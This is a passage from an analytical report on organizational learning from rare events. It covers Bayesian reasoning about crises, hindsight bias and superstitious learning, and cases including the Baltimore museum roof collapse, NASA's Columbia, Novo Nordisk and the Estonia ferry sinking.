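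Meyer's approach also assumed that a hospital would settle down again after the disturbance. This matters because an interruption can test an organization only if that organization is still there afterward. The assumption was reasonable for a strike, which ends, but it failed a few years later, when Meyer, Brooks and Goes (1990), in *Environmental Jolts and Industry Revolutions*, set out to follow 30 hospitals. In the six weeks before the first interviews, two of the hospitals merged, three were acquired by other organizations, and seven changed their chief executive. The researchers concluded that while an entire industry is being overturned "there is no equilibrium to be sought," and they had to build a new framework.

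### From a broken routine to a new structure

Together, the two studies suggest that when a routine breaks, hidden dependencies become visible. People improvise to get around them and, in doing so, discover what they are able to do. Some of these improvisations then become a permanent part of the organization. The history of the museum's repair shop shows all of these steps.

The museum used a turntable in the middle of the roundhouse to move locomotives and cars in and out. The collapse damaged the turntable and at least fifteen exhibits, and the staff found that without the turntable they could not take the exhibits away for repair. Builders had to put up the new roof with the crushed locomotives still underneath. Having outside workshops do all the repairs would also have cost more than the insurance payment for the collection.

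Ed Williams, the deputy director and chief curator, proposed using the $5 million to set up the museum's own repair shop. The idea was practical partly because the museum had been collecting old machine-shop equipment for years, including giant lathes for turning locomotive wheels, and this equipment could still be used for its original purpose. According to the B&O Railroad Museum's *Roof Collapse*, the 27,000-square-foot shop spent more than a decade on the damaged collection and now repairs other pieces as well.

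After an interruption, people sometimes repair what broke without seeing what it depended on. Lee and colleagues give the example of the oil company BP. An accident at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and the following year one of its pipelines in Alaska leaked for five days. BP improved safety in refining after the first accident and in pipelines after the second, but did not deal with a wider culture that put profit ahead of safety. In 2010 its Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people. On this account, the earlier accidents exposed the weakness, but each division saw only its own part of it.

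People may also fail to improvise. Under threat, some organizations centralize control and fall back on familiar responses, a tendency called threat rigidity.

A successful improvisation may not last. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, as many as 25,000 people from more than 130 agencies and volunteer groups joined the ground response. They had no plan for working together and no appointed leader, and Lee and colleagues cite research attributing the success to individuals who turned up and started work. That is strong evidence of an ability that no agency had in its plans. But such a collaboration ends when its task is done unless somebody decides to keep it going and finds the money.

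The sequence can also start without a disaster. In 1993 a mock inspection at the Danish insulin maker Novo Nordisk, modeled on those of the US Food and Drug Administration, found so many problems that the company risked losing its license to sell insulin in the United States. The insulin itself was fine and no patient had been harmed, but the company could not document every detail of the manufacturing process.

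### How far one museum can carry the claim

The museum study is good evidence that the sequence can happen, but it cannot show how often, because it covers only one small organization that recovered. For a time, the museum's leaders considered not reopening. If they had closed it permanently, there would have been no staff to interview in 2006, and similar improvisation in the first week might have gone unrecorded. To estimate how often interruptions lead to new abilities, researchers would need to study a set of organizations that suffered comparable damage, including those that shut down.

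The evidence also comes largely from people who had reason to be proud. Wilson, the director, told a reporter in November 2004 that the collapse had gone "from a tragedy to a triumph." *Learning Through Rare Events* cites a talk he gave in October 2005, titled "Tragedy to triumph," at the University of Michigan, where three of the four researchers worked. By the time of the interviews in October 2006, he had been telling the story this way for two years, and hindsight bias would have made the recovery seem more natural than it had felt in the parking lot. The teaching case is not an independent check, because Sutcliffe supervised it and it uses the same interviews.

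This matters mainly for the claim about identity, which rests on how people remember and describe their own organization. It doesn't cast doubt on the flaws in the roof, which engineers established by examining the trusses and testing the materials.

Some evidence also suggests that the change of identity began before the storm. A festival for a million people was already very different from a quiet display of locomotives. The roundhouse was a popular place for political fundraisers and private receptions, and the museum had planned a black-tie gala there for March 1, 2003, two weeks after the roof fell. The redevelopment plan also predated the storm, but it had stalled for lack of funds. Then news of the collapse went around the world, and by May 2005 the museum had about $20 million from its insurers and $8 million from donors and governments, more than five times its endowment. Most of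 that money went on replacing what the museum had lost, but the rebuilding also let its directors achieve goals they had put off for years. Some of the San Francisco executives had likewise used the doctors' strike to introduce unrelated changes.

Money and an old plan could therefore explain much of the new visitor experience, even if the museum discovered no hidden abilities. They explain less about the repair shop. The insurance paid for it, but the museum describes it as a by-product of the collapse, and it exists because a curator with too little money for outside repairs saw another use for a collection of old machine tools.

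## What a single event can and cannot prove

A roof's collapse is stronger evidence that the roof was bad if sound roofs rarely fall in the same weather. At the Baltimore museum, engineers could settle the matter by inspecting the roof. A chain of command, or a habit of not passing on bad news, is much harder to test, so investigators often have to judge it from the event.

### One crisis and one quiet year

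Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the amount by which an event should change a belief. To find the probability of a weakness after a crisis, take its probability beforehand, multiply by the probability of such a crisis in an organization that has the weakness, and divide by the probability of such a crisis overall. In symbols, with W for the weakness, C for the crisis and a vertical bar for "given":

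P(W | C) = P(C | W) × P(W) / P(C)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.30 probability that nobody in a company has clear authority in an emergency. In any one year, the company has a 0.10 chance of a crisis if it has this weakness and a 0.02 chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a crisis is 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.02, or 0.044. Of that, 0.030 is the chance that the company has both the weakness and a crisis, so after one crisis the probability of the weakness rises from 0.30 to 0.030 / 0.044, or about 0.68.

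A quiet year has much less effect. The chance of no crisis is 0.90 with the weakness and 0.98 without it, so a quiet year lowers the probability of the weakness only from 0.30 to about 0.28. It would take about 19 quiet years to cancel out one crisis. This is a good reason to take rare events seriously, but a probability of 0.68 after a crisis is still far from proof. Executives who reorganized after every crisis of this kind would be trying to fix a weakness that wasn't there about a third of the time.

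The result depends on crises being five times as likely in weak companies as in sound ones. If the chance of a crisis in a sound company were 0.05 instead of 0.02, one crisis would raise the probability of weakness only to 0.46. If it were 0.10, the same as for weak companies, the probability of weakness would stay at 0.30, and the crisis would not be evidence of weakness. Investigators seldom know the chance of a crisis in a sound company, because they visit organizations that have had a crisis and rarely count the crises at sound ones.

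Details that come to light during a crisis can be much stronger evidence of organizational weakness than the crisis itself. Engineers sometimes delete the wrong database even when their backups work, so the deletion at GitLab was weak evidence about the company's backups. But a working backup system almost never leaves its storage folder empty, so finding the folder empty was strong evidence of failure, almost regardless of how much staff had trusted the backups before.

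### Parts that the event did not test

The museum's upper roof survived the snowstorm undamaged, although it had the same flaws as the lower one. Survival is good evidence of strength only if the event put a real load on the part that survived.

Suppose a part of an organization has a 0.30 chance of being weak, and that under load a weak part always fails and a sound part never does. If a crisis loaded the part and it held, the probability of weakness falls to zero. If the crisis never loaded it, the probability stays at 0.30. If the part still works but nobody knows whether the crisis loaded it, and the chance that it did was one in ten, the probability falls only to about 0.28. After a crisis, managers may be tempted to treat every part that still works as if it had passed a test.

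The San Francisco doctors' strike tested only whether hospitals could cope with too few patients and too little income. A hospital that did well might still have struggled in an epidemic, which brings too many patients.

### Estimating what two reviews missed

After a crisis, an organization may review itself and also have outsiders review it. If the two reviews are independent, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

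Suppose an internal review finds 12 weaknesses and an outside review finds 9, of which 6 are on both lists. The outside review found half of the weaknesses on the internal list. If it also found half of all weaknesses, the total is twice 9, or 18. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, so 12 × 9 / 6 = 18. Together the reviews found 12 + 9 − 6 = 15 weaknesses, which leaves an estimated 3 that neither found.

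With numbers this small the estimate is unstable. An overlap of 4 would have given a total of 27.

The more serious problem is that the reviews may share blind spots. Suppose the company has another ten weaknesses that neither team could have found, because both interviewed the same managers and read the same documents. The true total is then 28, but the estimate is still 18, because those ten don't change how many weaknesses each team found or how many both found.

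The estimate can be too low even if every weakness can be found. If each review has a 90 percent chance of finding each of 10 obvious weaknesses and a 10 percent chance of finding each of 20 obscure ones, each review would find 11 on average, with about 8 in common. The formula would then give a total of about 15 instead of 30, because both teams found the obvious weaknesses and so their findings overlap heavily. The estimate can also be too high if the outsiders deliberately look where the insiders did not, because that makes the overlap smaller.

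An unplanned event can help because it doesn't depend on the reviewers' assumptions, such as the French planners' belief that the power stations would keep running through a general strike.

There is also a mathematical limit on what anyone can infer about things that have never happened. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, studied the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. A standard estimate of this probability, the Good–Turing estimate, is the share of past observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. For an organization with one crisis on record, that share is 100 percent, so the estimated probability that the next crisis will be of a new kind is also 100 percent.

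With more data, the estimate works well for some patterns of events, such as those with a great many rare kinds. But Mossel and Ohannessian proved that for any method there is some pattern on which its proportional error won't reliably shrink toward zero, however long the record. In a simplified version of one of their examples, two plants each have 1,000 uneventful days on record. The daily chance of something new is one in a million at one plant and one in 100 million at the other. Both plants would almost certainly produce this record, so any method has to give them the same estimate, even though one is a hundred times as dangerous. Investigators therefore need assumptions from outside the record, such as engineering knowledge of how the plant can fail.

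### Knowing how it turned out

So far, the calculations have assumed that people judge the probabilities fairly. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was, makes this difficult. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 article, reports classic experiments on this bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving the outcome, which was different for each group. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

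Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Students who read of a Gurkha victory also thought that outcome more likely than the uninformed group did. In all 24 such comparisons across the experiment, students who had read of an outcome rated it more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

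The outcome also changed which facts the students thought were important. The description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who were given no outcome rated this fact 4.3, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. A warning sign in an old memo may look important after an accident for the same reason.

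In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. This barely helped, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, students estimated how other people who did not know the outcome had answered, and they credited those people with foresight too. A manager who reviews a colleague's decision after an accident has much the same task.

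In the example of the company without clear authority, hindsight might lead investigators who know about the weakness and what followed to raise their estimate of how often it causes a crisis. If they raised it from 0.10 to about 0.18, roughly the average distortion in the first experiment, the probability of the weakness after a crisis would be 0.79 instead of 0.68. The distortion would matter less if they raised their estimate for sound companies in proportion, but nothing about a crisis prompts them to think about sound companies.

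Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The two failures may not be independent, since both studies also looked at depressive symptoms and the wording of their main results is almost identical.

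Hindsight bias is still a concern despite this evidence. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the original article, notes that researchers have found it in many real settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases. But its size in any particular postmortem is unknown, so nobody can simply subtract it. According to the retrospective, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. In a postmortem, that would mean reading the messages and reports in the order staff received them, including the many alarms that came to nothing.

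Fischhoff's main worry was that people learn little from an event once they come to feel that they saw it coming. People test their beliefs partly by noticing when events surprise them. If the surprise disappears, they have little reason to change the beliefs that failed to predict the event.

### Finding what the method looks for

An investigator also has to decide where to look and when to stop. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared eight manuals for accident investigators. Each manual contained an *accident model*, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. The causes investigators found reflected the model and usually became a list of specific things to fix. All eight manuals relied on what the researchers call complex linear models, in which causes lead step by step to the accident. An investigator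 using such a model would tend to find a faulty step and might miss the slow drift that Sidney Dekker described.

Every cause has earlier causes, so where an investigation stops also matters. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) argues that this choice is partly arbitrary, which leaves more room for the investigators' assumptions. At GitLab, an investigator who stopped at the deletion would have recommended more careful engineers. One who stopped at the rejected emails would have fixed the email, and one who went further would have found that nobody was responsible for testing backups. All three would have been right about the facts, but only the last would have given the company a reason to put somebody in charge of backups.

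A wide search creates a different problem, because it will probably find a flaw even in an ordinary company. If investigators examine 20 areas of an ordinary company, and each has a 10 percent chance of containing an embarrassing flaw, they have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. Even if a weak company were certain to have such a flaw, finding one would raise the probability that the company is weak only from 0.30 to about 0.33. Lagadec's warning that critical investigators almost always find something applies to this kind of evidence. The flaws may be real and worth repairing but have little to do with the crisis.

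The link between causes and remedies is also looser than the manuals suggest. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg and colleagues, 2010), a follow-up study, examines how considerations other than the causes of an accident decide what investigators recommend. Cost is likely one of them, since a new checklist is cheaper than a new department and a company can introduce a checklist whatever caused the accident.

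### What people believed beforehand

Two reasonable people can apply Bayes' rule to the same crisis and still disagree. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the company has the weakness, while a critic thinks the chance is 90 percent. If both accept that crises are five times as likely in companies with the weakness, one crisis raises the executive's estimate to about 5 percent and the critic's to about 98 percent. It would take three crises to raise the executive's estimate above 50 percent, and if crises are rare, that could take a lifetime.

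People may not even agree on what a crisis is worth as evidence. An executive who is sure that the company is sound can call the crisis a freak event that could have happened to anyone. This assumes that the crisis was as likely in a sound company as in a weak one, and on that assumption no number of crises would change the executive's mind. William Starbuck, in *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, observes that "people are unlikely to learn if they think they have nothing to learn." Uncertainty after a rare event also makes people act cautiously and search for more data. That is sensible when more data exist, but after a unique event the search may only delay a decision.

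Starbuck concludes that individuals and organizations rarely learn effectively from rare events. He still thinks they should try, because those that make an active effort can benefit a great deal. But it is hard for them to know afterward whether what they learned is true.

### When confidence grows faster than competence

*Superstitious learning* means confidently concluding from experience that one thing caused another when it did not. The idea goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1948 dropped food into pigeons' cages at regular intervals. The birds began to repeat whatever they had been doing when the food first appeared, such as walking in circles. Levitt and March applied the idea to organizations.

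Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, points out that managers may not know whether things went well, let alone why. A bank that absorbs another no longer has separate accounts for the part it bought. Managers may then take the number of deals they have done as a sign of their skill. If confidence grows faster than competence, the organization is in what Zollo calls a *confidence trap*. Banc One, for example, had long experience of moving the banks it bought onto its own computer systems. In Colorado, it bought a bank that was already changing systems and tried to complete both changes at once, which led to a long period of instability.

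To test the idea, Zollo surveyed the 250 largest bank holding companies in the United States in 1996. The main analysis covers 167 acquisitions by 29 banks that had each made at least five. A senior manager at each bank rated its acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great." For each new acquisition, Zollo calculated the share of earlier ones that the manager thought successful. Zollo measured actual performance by comparing the bank's stock return over the next three years with that of a portfolio of companies of similar size and valuation.

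The managers' ratings had almost no correlation with the stock returns (0.06). The managers may have misjudged their acquisitions, or a bank's stock price may be a poor measure of any one purchase. Either way, the banks had no reliable measure of an acquisition's success to learn from.

Banks that rated their past acquisitions more highly did worse on the next one. With other factors held constant, a bank one standard deviation above average in perceived success had a three-year return about 21 percentage points lower. This could be because a run of good results tends to be followed by more average ones, or because managers who think they have done badly may try harder. Zollo therefore added a stricter test. If experience mainly builds competence, the gap between what managers believe and what they achieve should narrow as they do more deals, but it widened. In the fuller analysis, high perceived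 success went with a return about 14 points lower at a bank with average experience, and about 32 points lower at a bank with one standard deviation more experience, or about ten more acquisitions.

Writing things down seemed to help. Zollo counted each bank's tools for managing acquisitions, such as checklists, manuals and staffing models. The penalty disappeared at a bank with average experience and a tool count one standard deviation above average. Zollo concludes that this much investment removes the problem, but the coefficients support that only for banks with average experience. A bank one standard deviation above average in both tools and experience would still have a penalty of about 13 points. Banks that had bought both strong and weak targets were also less prone to the trap. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, the version Zollo published in 2009, reports the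 same overall pattern.

The managers in the study gave all their ratings in 1996, after the acquisitions, so the ratings may differ from what people at the banks believed before each deal, possibly because of hindsight. The 167 acquisitions also came from only 29 banks, though allowing for differences between the most active banks did not change the results much. The evidence about confidence is suggestive. The evidence is more convincing on the narrower point that experience alone did not improve performance.

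Acquisitions are also less rare than the crises in this report's other cases, since the banks had already made about eleven on average. An organization that has been through only one crisis has less experience to be overconfident about, but it also has no second crisis that could show that it learned the wrong lesson.

### Getting more from noisy evidence

One reply to this pessimism is that some of what looks like noise contains useful information. In *Noise as Signal in Learning from Rare Events* (2018), Maslach, Branzei and colleagues studied makers of medical devices, who must report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when one of their devices may have harmed someone. The FDA publishes these reports in a searchable public database. The data are messy because nobody checks the reports thoroughly and a manufacturer that blames the user for an accident doesn't have to file one.

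The study's online appendix describes 14 interviews with 12 people in the industry. Managers used the database to find out how devices like theirs could fail. They learned of their direct competitors' major failures from sales staff and personal contacts rather than from the database. If their own device had a fault that nobody else reported, they tried to find out whether competitors had avoided the fault or had not reported it.

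The researchers then followed 13 manufacturers that had filed reports every month from 1997 to 2012. Each month they updated their estimate of each company's learning curve, the rate at which its reported failures rose or fell as it gained experience. They also measured how closely each company's curve had moved with the others. Companies whose curves moved more closely with others' later reported fewer failures, which the researchers interpret as learning from other companies' failures. They found that managers could pick out useful reports partly by how many there were and how late they arrived, with an average delay of 71 days. A report can be late because engineers spent time working out what had gone wrong, even though the delay may look like a sign of bad data.

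A delay in reporting can also mean concealment. Guidant, a maker of heart devices, paid $296 million because it took three years to report faulty parts. A delay is therefore a reason to read a report more closely rather than to trust it.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the interviews. The researchers argue that any sign of learning between the 13 companies is more impressive because they made different kinds of devices. But this difference could also mean that something else moved their curves together, such as a change in how companies reported, although the analysis accounted for regulation and trends over time. When the researchers used records from the wider industry to correct for how they had chosen the 13 companies, the estimated effect fell by almost two-thirds but remained significant. Companies also decide what to report, so fewer reports do not necessarily mean fewer failures.

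The database also makes learning easier by pooling events that are rare for each company. An organization whose crisis has no counterpart elsewhere can't pool events, but it can follow the advice of March, Sproull and Tamuz to examine the one event in more detail and from more viewpoints. One crisis can contain many smaller tests, as when GitLab's outage tested the backups, failure notices, database settings and public monitoring site in a single night, with a separate result for each.

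The gain from additional evidence depends on how independent the pieces are. In the earlier example, one piece of evidence that was five times as likely in a weak company raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.68. A second, independent piece of the same strength would raise it to 0.91. But if the second piece only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 0.68. Ten employees who all read the same internal memo about a crisis count as roughly one witness, while an engineer, a customer and a night-shift dispatcher who each saw a different part of the crisis provide much more evidence.

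Quick conclusions can also do little harm if people can easily test them. *Rapid Learning and Adaptive Search in Complex Environments* used a computer simulation to study managers who underestimate the noise in their results and so change their minds too readily. These managers made more mistakes early on but corrected them through further experiments. After a rare event, an organization has to create such experiments itself, as GitLab did with its daily restoration tests.

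### Interpretations that people share and interpretations that are right

Examining an event from more viewpoints tends to produce more interpretations. An organization can't act on all of them, since people who work together need roughly the same idea of what they are doing and why.

March, Sproull and Tamuz distinguished two standards for learning, which Rerup and Zbaracki (2021) define in *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*. Learning is *valid* to the extent that people can use it to understand, predict and control what happens. It is *reliable* to the extent that the resulting understanding is public, stable and shared. A shared belief can be reliable in this sense and still be false.

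Before the Challenger accident, NASA's view that O-ring damage was acceptable was reliable in the sense that it was widely shared, but it was not valid. The Convair director's warning about DC-10 cargo doors was valid, but it went no further than a memo. An organization may argue indefinitely if it cares only about validity, or accept the first inoffensive explanation if it cares only about agreement.

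The two standards conflict most after a rare event, because the shared explanation may go untested for years while staff build rules and training around it. Zollo's remedy has this risk too. Writing a manual forces people to state what they think caused what, which makes errors easier to spot, but it also keeps a mistaken explanation in use longer.

People can sometimes agree on a test without agreeing on an explanation. Staff who disagree about whether a data loss came from carelessness, poor tools or weak management can still agree to check every day that the backups work. This is harder when the disputed weakness is in the leadership, because there is no daily test of whether a board and a chief executive would cooperate in an emergency. People then have to settle on an interpretation by argument, and some have more power than others over the result, as Rerup and Zbaracki found in their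 study of how four parties learned from the 1994 sinking of the ferry Estonia.

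## Who decides what the event revealed

Senior managers, engineers, regulators and victims' families may interpret the same event differently because they see different parts of it and have different things to lose. Usually only one interpretation becomes official, and it determines which weaknesses anyone will try to repair.

### What senior managers miss

Beck and Plowman (2009), in *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly*, argue that organizations overlook what is new about a rare event because they leave its interpretation to the people at the top. Senior managers tend to compare the event with earlier strategic decisions, while front-line managers compare it with recent technical problems. If the organization considers only the senior managers' comparison, it loses what front-line managers noticed. Beck and Plowman would give more of the interpretation to middle managers, who sit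 two or three levels below the chief executive and hear from people above, below and beside them.

Their model uses four stages of interpretation that the researcher Lynn Isabella had described in 1990:

- *Anticipation*. People hear rumors and fragments of information, and notice mainly those that fit what they already believe. Middle managers should bring the conflicting ones into the open.
- *Confirmation*. People explain the event by comparing it with past events, often whichever they remember most easily. Middle managers should get people at different levels to exchange these explanations.
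- *Culmination*. People revise their explanations as they deal with the event. Middle managers should blend the revised versions so that everyone can act together.
- *Aftermath*. People judge what happened and who gained or lost, now with the benefit of hindsight. Middle managers should combine the judgments of senior and front-line staff into one account.

So middle managers encourage disagreement early on, when it costs little, and agreement later, when people have to act.

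Beck and Plowman illustrate the model with a case in which this did not happen, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. On the second day of the flight, video showed that a piece of foam might have broken off during launch and struck the wing. Some engineers thought this was dangerous, but managers at the Johnson Space Center pointed to the many launches in which foam had done no serious harm. A working group asked for pictures of the area the foam had probably hit, but senior managers ignored or refused every request. Some groups classified the strike as "out-of-family," meaning outside NASA's previous experience, and others as an accepted risk. Senior managers set up a team to study the foam, but it had low status and no authority to obtain the pictures. Sixteen days into the mission, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth.

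NASA had also missed an earlier chance to learn when it lost two robotic Mars probes in 1999. Officials saw no connection between robotic and crewed missions, schedule pressure left the reviews incomplete, and the groups that recommended lessons had little contact with the groups that were supposed to apply them.

The Columbia case is good evidence that top managers can miss something new when they interpret an event, but weaker evidence for the proposed remedy. By Beck and Plowman's account, people near the middle of NASA saw that they needed more information and developed other explanations of the foam strike. They were already doing much of what the model recommends for the confirmation stage, but they couldn't order a photograph. Beck and Plowman acknowledge that differences in power can block the process, and that a sudden event may leave no time for it. They also took the case from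 other people's research and did not use it to test the model. A test would need to compare organizations whose middle managers had this role with similar organizations where they did not.

They also hope that the biases of one group will counteract those of another. That works only if the biases differ. Before the Challenger accident, people at several levels of NASA had come to accept O-ring damage, so pooling their views might only have made them more confident.

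For the aftermath stage, Beck and Plowman cite a proposal by the safety researcher David Woods for a "quasi-independent group" that would work across an organization's units and compile a full account of the event. In the 1990s, the insulin maker Novo Nordisk had created a permanent group with a similar position.

### Bad news at Novo Nordisk

The mock inspection that put Novo Nordisk's American license at risk in 1993 surprised its senior managers. *Novo Nordisk (A)*, a teaching case by Kamper, Podolny and Roberts (1999), traces the problem to poor communication between headquarters in Denmark and the company's American operations. The company had failed to adapt as the FDA changed its regulations. It was also young, formed in 1989 by the merger of two Danish firms that had competed fiercely. It had to withdraw the product it made for the American market and tell customers there to get their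 medicine from its main competitor.

Claus Rerup's *Attentional Triangulation* (2009) explains the crisis by what people in the company paid attention to. This differed between levels of the hierarchy, and nobody put the weak signs of danger together. Rerup distinguishes three dimensions of attention. *Stability* is how long people keep their attention on an issue, *vividness* is how rich and detailed their picture of it is, and *coherence* is how well the attention of different levels and units fits together. "Attentional triangulation" is Rerup's term for combining all three to identify issues that could become critical.

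An organization can be strong on some of these dimensions and weak on another. A quality department might follow the FDA's rules for years and understand them in great detail, which would give it stability and vividness. The company could still fail an inspection if its factory managers were watching output and its executives were watching sales. Hiring more quality specialists would not help much, because the company would still lack coherence.

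After the crisis, according to Kamper and colleagues, the company wrote down a "Novo Nordisk Way of Management," including a list of "Fundamentals," and created a group of facilitators to make sure every unit followed it. A reviewer from outside a unit can report a problem that its own managers would rather keep to themselves.

A second route can make a warning much more likely to reach the chief executive. Suppose the warning has to pass through three managers, and each passes it on 70 percent of the time. It arrives about 34 percent of the time. If facilitators have an independent 50 percent chance of finding the same problem and reporting it to the chief executive, the chief executive hears of it about 67 percent of the time. The gain is smaller if the facilitators talk mainly to the managers who are holding the warning back. Facilitators may also miss problems that the Fundamentals don't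 cover, just as an auditor would miss problems that aren't on a checklist.

FDA inspectors have continued to find problems at the company. In 2013, the agency criticized practices at a Danish plant that could have allowed non-sterile production (Gaffney, *Sterility Violations Form Basis of FDA Warning Letter to Novo Nordisk*, 2013). Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) described a report of suicidal thoughts in a patient taking semaglutide, the company's drug for diabetes and obesity. The report arrived in December 2024, but nobody reviewed it until FDA inspectors pointed it out in February 2025. These cases suggest that internal reviewers are no substitute for outside inspectors, but they don't prove that the facilitators were useless, since nobody has counted the problems the facilitators caught.

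### The sinking of the Estonia

When an event affects several organizations, no chief executive can interpret it for all of them. On September 28, 1994, the ferry Estonia sank in a Baltic storm on its way from Tallinn to Stockholm, killing 852 of the 989 people on board. The prime ministers of Estonia, Finland and Sweden agreed to set up a joint commission, which published its final report in December 1997.

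The commission concluded that waves had broken the locks on the bow visor, a hinged section of the bow that swung up to let vehicles on and off. The top of the loading ramp fitted into a housing inside the visor, so when the visor fell off, it pulled the ramp open. Water then flooded the car deck and the ship rolled over. The BBC reported at the time that the commission had found the locks should have been five times stronger.

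Meyer Werft, the German shipyard that had built the ferry, stood to lose its reputation and perhaps a great deal of money. A lawyer for the yard told The Independent that the ship had sailed for 14 years without problems, and that the report rested on theoretical models. The first point is weak, because years in moderate waves are little evidence of how the locks would hold in a severe storm. The yard had also set up its own inquiry by a group of German experts. According to *Estonia bomb theory revives* in Liability Risk and Insurance, the group presented evidence of small explosions and also blamed poor maintenance, a wrongly placed bulkhead and the crew's failure to refasten the visor.

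Maritime authorities also had an interest in the answer, because someone had certified the ship as safe. *Final Report of Preliminary Assessment of New Findings on MV ESTONIA Accident* (Roosipuu, Rikson and Zachau, 2025) describes how the checks had failed. The ship first sailed under the Finnish flag, and a Finnish decree excused the national maritime administration from surveying the hulls of ships with a valid certificate from a classification society, a private body that sets technical standards and inspects ships. But Finland had not authorized the ship's classification society, Bureau Veritas, to check whether the ship met the international safety convention. Neither the administration nor Bureau Veritas examined the visor's locks for approval.

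Other ferry companies faced the cost of changing their ships. The bibliography of *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* lists a July 1995 headline about British plans for changes costing up to £1 million a ship.

Many of the victims' relatives wanted the governments to recover the bodies, and some suspected a cover-up. In February 1995 the three governments instead agreed to leave the wreck where it was, as a grave, and to make diving there a crime. They also planned to cover the wreck, and this added to the air of official secrecy, according to The Maritime Executive's *Investigation Reaffirms "Bow Visor" Theory for Sinking of the Estonia* (2023). Roosipuu and colleagues found that these decisions were the main source of criticism of the commission's work, although the commission had made none of them.

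Some of the suspicion had a basis. Kurm (2007), in *The Estonia Debate Continues*, explains that Estonia's government set up a committee in 2005 after a Swedish judge confirmed a television report that the ferry had carried military equipment in September 1994. The authorities had kept the equipment secret, but its presence didn't explain why the bow had failed.

### What the conflict did to the lesson

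In September 2020 a television documentary showed a hole in the ship's starboard side that the commission had not known about. Sweden and Finland changed their laws to let investigators work at the wreck. A survey in 2022 produced almost 45,000 photographs, which the investigators combined into a three-dimensional model. The damage matched the shape of a bedrock ridge under the ship, and hull samples showed no sign of an explosion or collision. Roosipuu and colleagues concluded that the ship had sunk because its bow failed, as the commission had found, and that the seabed had made the hole.

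They did overturn one of the commission's findings, that the Estonia had been seaworthy. The ship did not meet an international requirement for an upper extension of the collision bulkhead, a watertight wall behind the bow. The authorities could have granted an exemption if it stayed within 20 nautical miles of land, but nobody had issued one. It should not have been sailing between Tallinn and Stockholm. The commission had reported the fault in the bulkhead in 1997 but still called the ship seaworthy.

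In *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, Rerup and Mark Zbaracki use the case to argue that conflict is an essential part of learning from rare events. They find that the dispute sometimes produced knowledge that was both valid and reliable, but more often the knowledge was only partly so. They don't regard the partial results as failures, because each party considered aspects of the event that others had neglected.

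The later history gives this argument some support, though conflict seems to have helped most when someone could test an objection by measurement. The commission's analysis stopped at the point where a few thousand tonnes of water on the car deck would make the ship lean far enough for water to enter through other openings. Critics asked how the ship could then have sunk so fast, and Swedish agencies paid for studies that modeled the sinking up to the capsize. The survey of the wreck also followed public doubts. But the same conflict sustained the explosion theory for decades, and some relatives went to court over it.

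It also did little to delay the most urgent repairs, because a ferry company could weld a bow door shut without deciding whether the shipyard or the maintenance crew was to blame. Soon after the sinking, five ferry companies ordered crews to do this, according to The Independent's *Waves broke ferry door, video shows*. New safety rules for ferries followed in 1996, while the commission was still at work. Estonian World's *How the sinking of MS Estonia changed passenger ships forever* reports that bow visors now survive mainly on short coastal routes.

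Lloyd's List's *Estonia was a casualty of 'organisational culture' failings* describes the view of SAYFR, a Norwegian safety consultancy, that the commission made up its mind too soon and that this led to 26 years of conspiracy theories. The commission had published its technical conclusions in April 1995. In the final report, JAIC's *Estonia*, its members wrote that these conclusions still largely held and that they were unanimous on every point. The main conclusion has since survived a detailed survey of the wreck, so deciding early probably harmed trust in the commission more than the accuracy of its findings.

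### Structural causes and individual blame

The Estonia's officers did not slow down after two reports of metallic noises from the bow. Investigators who looked only at the ship's last hour might have blamed them. The investigators looked more widely and found that the officers could not see the bow visor from where they steered, and that the indicator lamps on the bridge did not show when it had come off. Visors had failed on other ships, but nobody in the industry had collected the reports systematically, so the crew had probably never heard of those failures.

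The scope of an inquiry partly depends on who commissions it. The shipyard's experts put much of the blame on maintenance, the crew and explosions, none of which were the yard's responsibility. The governments' commission emphasized the yard's design, although it also reported that the Finnish administration had not checked the locks. It called the ship seaworthy, which suited the authorities that had let it sail, but that is not evidence that anyone pressured the commission. A sponsor can influence the result just by choosing the questions and the people who answer them.

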